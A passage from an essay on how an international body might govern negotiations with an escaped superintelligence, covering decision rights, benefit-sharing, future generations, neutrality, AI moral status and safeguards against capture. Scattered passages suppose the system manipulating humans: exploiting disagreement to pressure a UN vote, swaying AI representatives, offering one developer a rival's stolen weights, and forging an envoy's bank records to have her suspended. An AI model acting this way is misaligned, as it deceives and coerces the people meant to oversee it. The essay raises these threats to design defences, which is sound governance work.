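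Assemblies are also expensive and slow to convene, as *Habermolt* (2026) acknowledges. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which could reduce the time needed from months to hours. This is worth trying for most subjects, but using AI representatives to decide how to answer a superintelligence would be reckless unless someone could show that the superintelligence had no influence over them.

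The remaining possibility is to act first and ask for consent afterwards, as doctors do with an unconscious patient. This may be unavoidable in the first hour, but later consent is weak evidence that the decision was right, because people tend to forgive a gamble that paid off and anyone the decision killed can't object. Rost also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. This is another reason to limit the director to short truces that others can still end.

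The body could easily answer the same offer differently depending on which of these sources of authority it relied on. Suppose a system in an American data centre offers a cheap cure for every drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis in exchange for the use of 50,000 advanced chips for a year. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, mostly in Asia and Africa. The answers below are plausible guesses.

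| Who decides | Likely answer | Main reason | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, by majority vote | Accept | Most have no such chips to lose, and many have patients | Days or weeks |
| Scientists | Refuse, but offer a few hundred isolated chips for a cure for one strain | They fear what the system could do with more computing power | Days |
| A citizens' assembly | Accept if the chips stay offline and the cure is free everywhere | Members have listened to both patients and security engineers | Months |
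| The director, with consent to follow | Grant one more day of running time and keep talking | It is the most she can reverse | Minutes |

The vote of states would also be the easiest to ignore, because the United States would have to supply the chips. A clever system could exploit the disagreement. If the envoys refused, it could announce the cure publicly and demand a vote in the General Assembly, where patients' families would be on its side. The charter should therefore settle beforehand who decides what.

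Hatfield and Trueblood favour scientists who are "on tap, but not on top", with wide public consultation and a role for elected politicians who specialise in science. For a contact body, the consultation would have to happen years before contact. An assembly could spend six months deciding what the envoys should never trade and how much risk would be acceptable for a great medical benefit. States could then adopt or reject its advice. During contact, scientists would estimate the risk and the director would act within the limits states had adopted. Politicians might still take over. Hatfield and Trueblood note that politicians led the response to COVID-19, and know of no country that handed lockdown decisions to an independent body.

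### Countries without frontier developers, and future people

Most countries have no frontier developer, but an escaped system could reach their hospitals and power stations as easily as anyone else's. These countries would share the danger without choosing it, and might get none of the benefits. If the tuberculosis deal went ahead under an American contract, a developer could patent the cure and sell it to the countries that needed it most.

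In *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the "International Law Supremacy" Principle*, Tzimas proposes treating increasingly autonomous AI and its creations under the doctrine of the common heritage of mankind, which lawyers developed mainly for places such as the deep seabed. Nobody owns the common heritage. States manage it together, use it peacefully, share the economic benefits and open the research to everyone. Tzimas also argues that no human deserves a patent on a discovery that no human caused.

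The argument for international control is stronger for a cure that a superintelligence might produce than for the chips it runs on. A company paid for the chips, and its government will not agree to let 190 others manage them. For countries without frontier developers, guaranteed benefits would be easier to obtain than a veto. The body could reserve some council seats for these countries and refuse to negotiate for any medicine or safety information that would not be available to every country. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025 has a comparable provision, under which participating manufacturers would aim to provide the organization with 20% of the vaccines and drugs they produce during a pandemic. Such a guarantee may not hold when supplies are short, but instructions for making a drug are easier to share than doses.

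Future people can't vote, join an assembly or ratify a decision before they have to live with it, yet counting them can change whether a deal is worth accepting. Suppose the cure would save ten million lives over ten years, but the extra computing power would slightly raise the chance that the system kills all eight billion people alive. If only present deaths count, the deal saves lives on average when the added risk is below 1 in 800. If 100 billion people who would otherwise live later also count, the limit falls to about 1 in 11,000. Nobody could estimate the risk well enough to distinguish between these limits, so even an honest scientist could not settle by calculation whether to accept the deal.

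Some people will reject the second calculation because they don't think a person who is never born has lost anything. They can still accept that those who will be born have an interest in the world they inherit. Rost discusses legal theories that treat a government as a fiduciary, someone who must act in another's interest. In these theories, the people a government serves need not have chosen it, but they must be able to revoke its authority. Children have this relationship with a trustee. Future people could have it with a contact body only if its deals were reversible, so no envoy should be able to promise a system permanent rights or permanent control of anything.

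The body could also appoint an official to argue for future people, as Wales has done since 2016 with its Future Generations Commissioner. The Welsh commissioner advises public bodies and cannot veto their decisions. An advisory role is probably right for a contact body too, since an official with a veto could block every risky decision, even if people alive today died as a result.

The envoys should leave aside the much larger question of whose values should prevail in the end. *Aligned to whom?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that states can agree to ban superintelligence without first agreeing on whom it should serve. A contact body could similarly arrange a month's truce without deciding what humanity ultimately wants, provided the truce does not decide it by accident.

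### Three meanings of neutrality

A contact body would presumably call itself neutral, as most international organisations do. Neutrality could mean favouring no state, favouring no company, or favouring neither humans nor the AI.

The most familiar kind of neutrality is neutrality between states, but it would not require the body to tell every state the same thing. Suppose the system reveals a flaw in India's power grid. If the envoys told all governments at once, India's enemies could use the flaw to attack the grid. The envoys should give India the details and tell the others only that the system has disclosed a flaw and the affected country knows. The same rule must apply when the flaw is in the grid of a country that most members dislike.

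Neutrality between companies is harder to maintain, because many of the body's experts may own shares in their former employers. The system might also offer one company an advantage at another's expense, such as a way for its developer to steal a rival's model weights. The envoys should refuse, warn the rival and continue their work. They should also offer every developer the same terms for reporting and access, even if its chief executive has been hostile to them.

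States and companies would mostly accept these two kinds of neutrality in principle, but argue over whether the body had lived up to them. Neutrality between humans and the AI is disputed even as a principle. A mediator who wants the AI's trust has a reason to promise it, but a body that speaks for humanity represents one of the two sides.

Mediators usually come from outside a dispute, as they did in the Iran hostage crisis. In 1980 American and Iranian officials would not negotiate directly over the 52 Americans held in Iran, so Algerian diplomats carried proposals between them. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England. Because Algeria was not a party to the dispute, it could certify that the hostages had left Iran. It did so on 20 January 1981, and the bank released the money.

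Talks between humans and a superintelligence would have no neutral third party of the kind Algeria has been in disputes between states. Any human mediator would belong to one of the parties, and would die with the rest if the talks went badly enough. An AI mediator would be suspected of favoring the superintelligence, particularly if it had learned from the same data or shared some of its aims.

The system might not need envoys to be neutral, however. A lawyer openly takes her client's side, yet the other party can rely on what she signs because she would lose her licence for lying about it. Envoys could earn this more limited trust by telling the system whom they represent, keeping their word and letting someone else hold the escrow. If they claimed to be neutral, a superintelligence probably wouldn't believe them, and might then doubt the true things they said.

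Whether the body ought to be neutral is a moral question that depends on whether an AI has interests that matter for their own sake. Tzimas thinks that a sufficiently autonomous AI would be a new kind of person, and that private or state ownership would wrong it. If he is right, a body that counted only human gains could agree to a grave wrong without recognizing it, such as ten years of forced work by a thousand copies of a system that suffered from it. Buchanan and Keohane's moral test would not prevent this, because they wrote it for human rights. Some people reply that humans may put themselves first because they built the machine, but parents also make their children and do not own them. The comparison is limited, however, because an AI might soon be able to overpower its makers.

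There are serious reasons not to give the AI's interests the same weight as people's. Nobody knows how to tell whether a system suffers, and a system that benefits from claiming to suffer will claim it. The AI could also copy itself, and if each copy's interests counted as much as a person's, nine billion copies could outweigh humanity without persuading anyone.

Without committing to either answer, the body could openly represent humans and accept a short list of limits on what it may do to the system, such as never deceiving it and never agreeing to deliberate cruelty. These limits would be a minor burden if the system turned out to feel nothing. A court-appointed guardian could argue for the system's interests, so that the envoys would not have to represent both sides. This would disappoint people who think an AI deserves an equal voice and annoy those, possibly the majority, who think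 a guardian for a machine is absurd.

### Guarding against capture

Capture happens when an institution comes to serve the people it is supposed to be independent of. Making a body more accountable does not always prevent this. Buchanan and Keohane write that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, and so has to act in line with their interests. A contact body needs rules that limit any one backer's influence, but most such rules take time that it may not have.

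Funding rules hinder an emergency response least because they take effect beforehand. If no state may supply more than 10% of the budget, the body needs at least ten contributors, and any one of them can leave without forcing it to close. An endowment would be safer still, but it would need $1 billion to provide $40 million a year at a 4% return. Either arrangement could delay the founding by a year or more compared with accepting money from one rich backer. The body should also keep a reserve that the director can spend immediately, or donors could exert control by delaying approval of emergency money.

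A single long term with no reappointment would free the body's director from having to please the states that might renew her contract, and requiring a large majority to choose her would stop one bloc from installing its candidate. But requiring too much agreement can leave posts empty. The World Trade Organization appoints the members of its appeals court by consensus, and after the United States blocked new appointments, the court had too few members to hear new cases from December 2019. In a contact body, a vacancy could leave nobody with the authority to answer a superintelligence. The outgoing director should therefore stay until a successor arrives, and deputies should already be in place. Because a bloc that likes her could prolong her term by obstructing the vote, the extension should end after perhaps six months, when a deputy would take over.

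Envoys can disclose their shareholdings, former employers and family ties when they join, which takes no time later. Disclosing the talks could make a breakdown more likely, because negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, according to research cited by Buchanan and Keohane. They still want a very strong presumption of openness, because the public can't respond to secret decisions by officials who don't answer to it. The body could publish each decision and its reasons after 30 days unless an outside panel extended the delay, withholding any passages that might persuade or endanger readers. Writing down reasons during the talks might take ten minutes per decision, which is tolerable when promising running time but far too long when sending an acknowledgement.

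Removing officers requires the most care, because a power meant for dismissing corrupt directors can also be used against independent ones. In April 2002, members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its first head, José Bustani. The United States had campaigned for his removal, accusing him of mismanagement. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year, too late to restore his independence or reassure his successors.

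A contact body could separate suspension from dismissal. Any two of three duty officers could suspend an envoy or the director immediately, and a deputy would take over within minutes. Dismissal would require a stated reason, a hearing before independent judges and a large majority of the council, which could take weeks. In the meantime, the suspended envoy or director would keep her salary but lose her access. A superintelligence could learn to exploit the quick suspensions, however. If it found one envoy too stubborn, it might send the duty officers a convincing forgery of her bank records, and they would have to decide within minutes whether to replace her.
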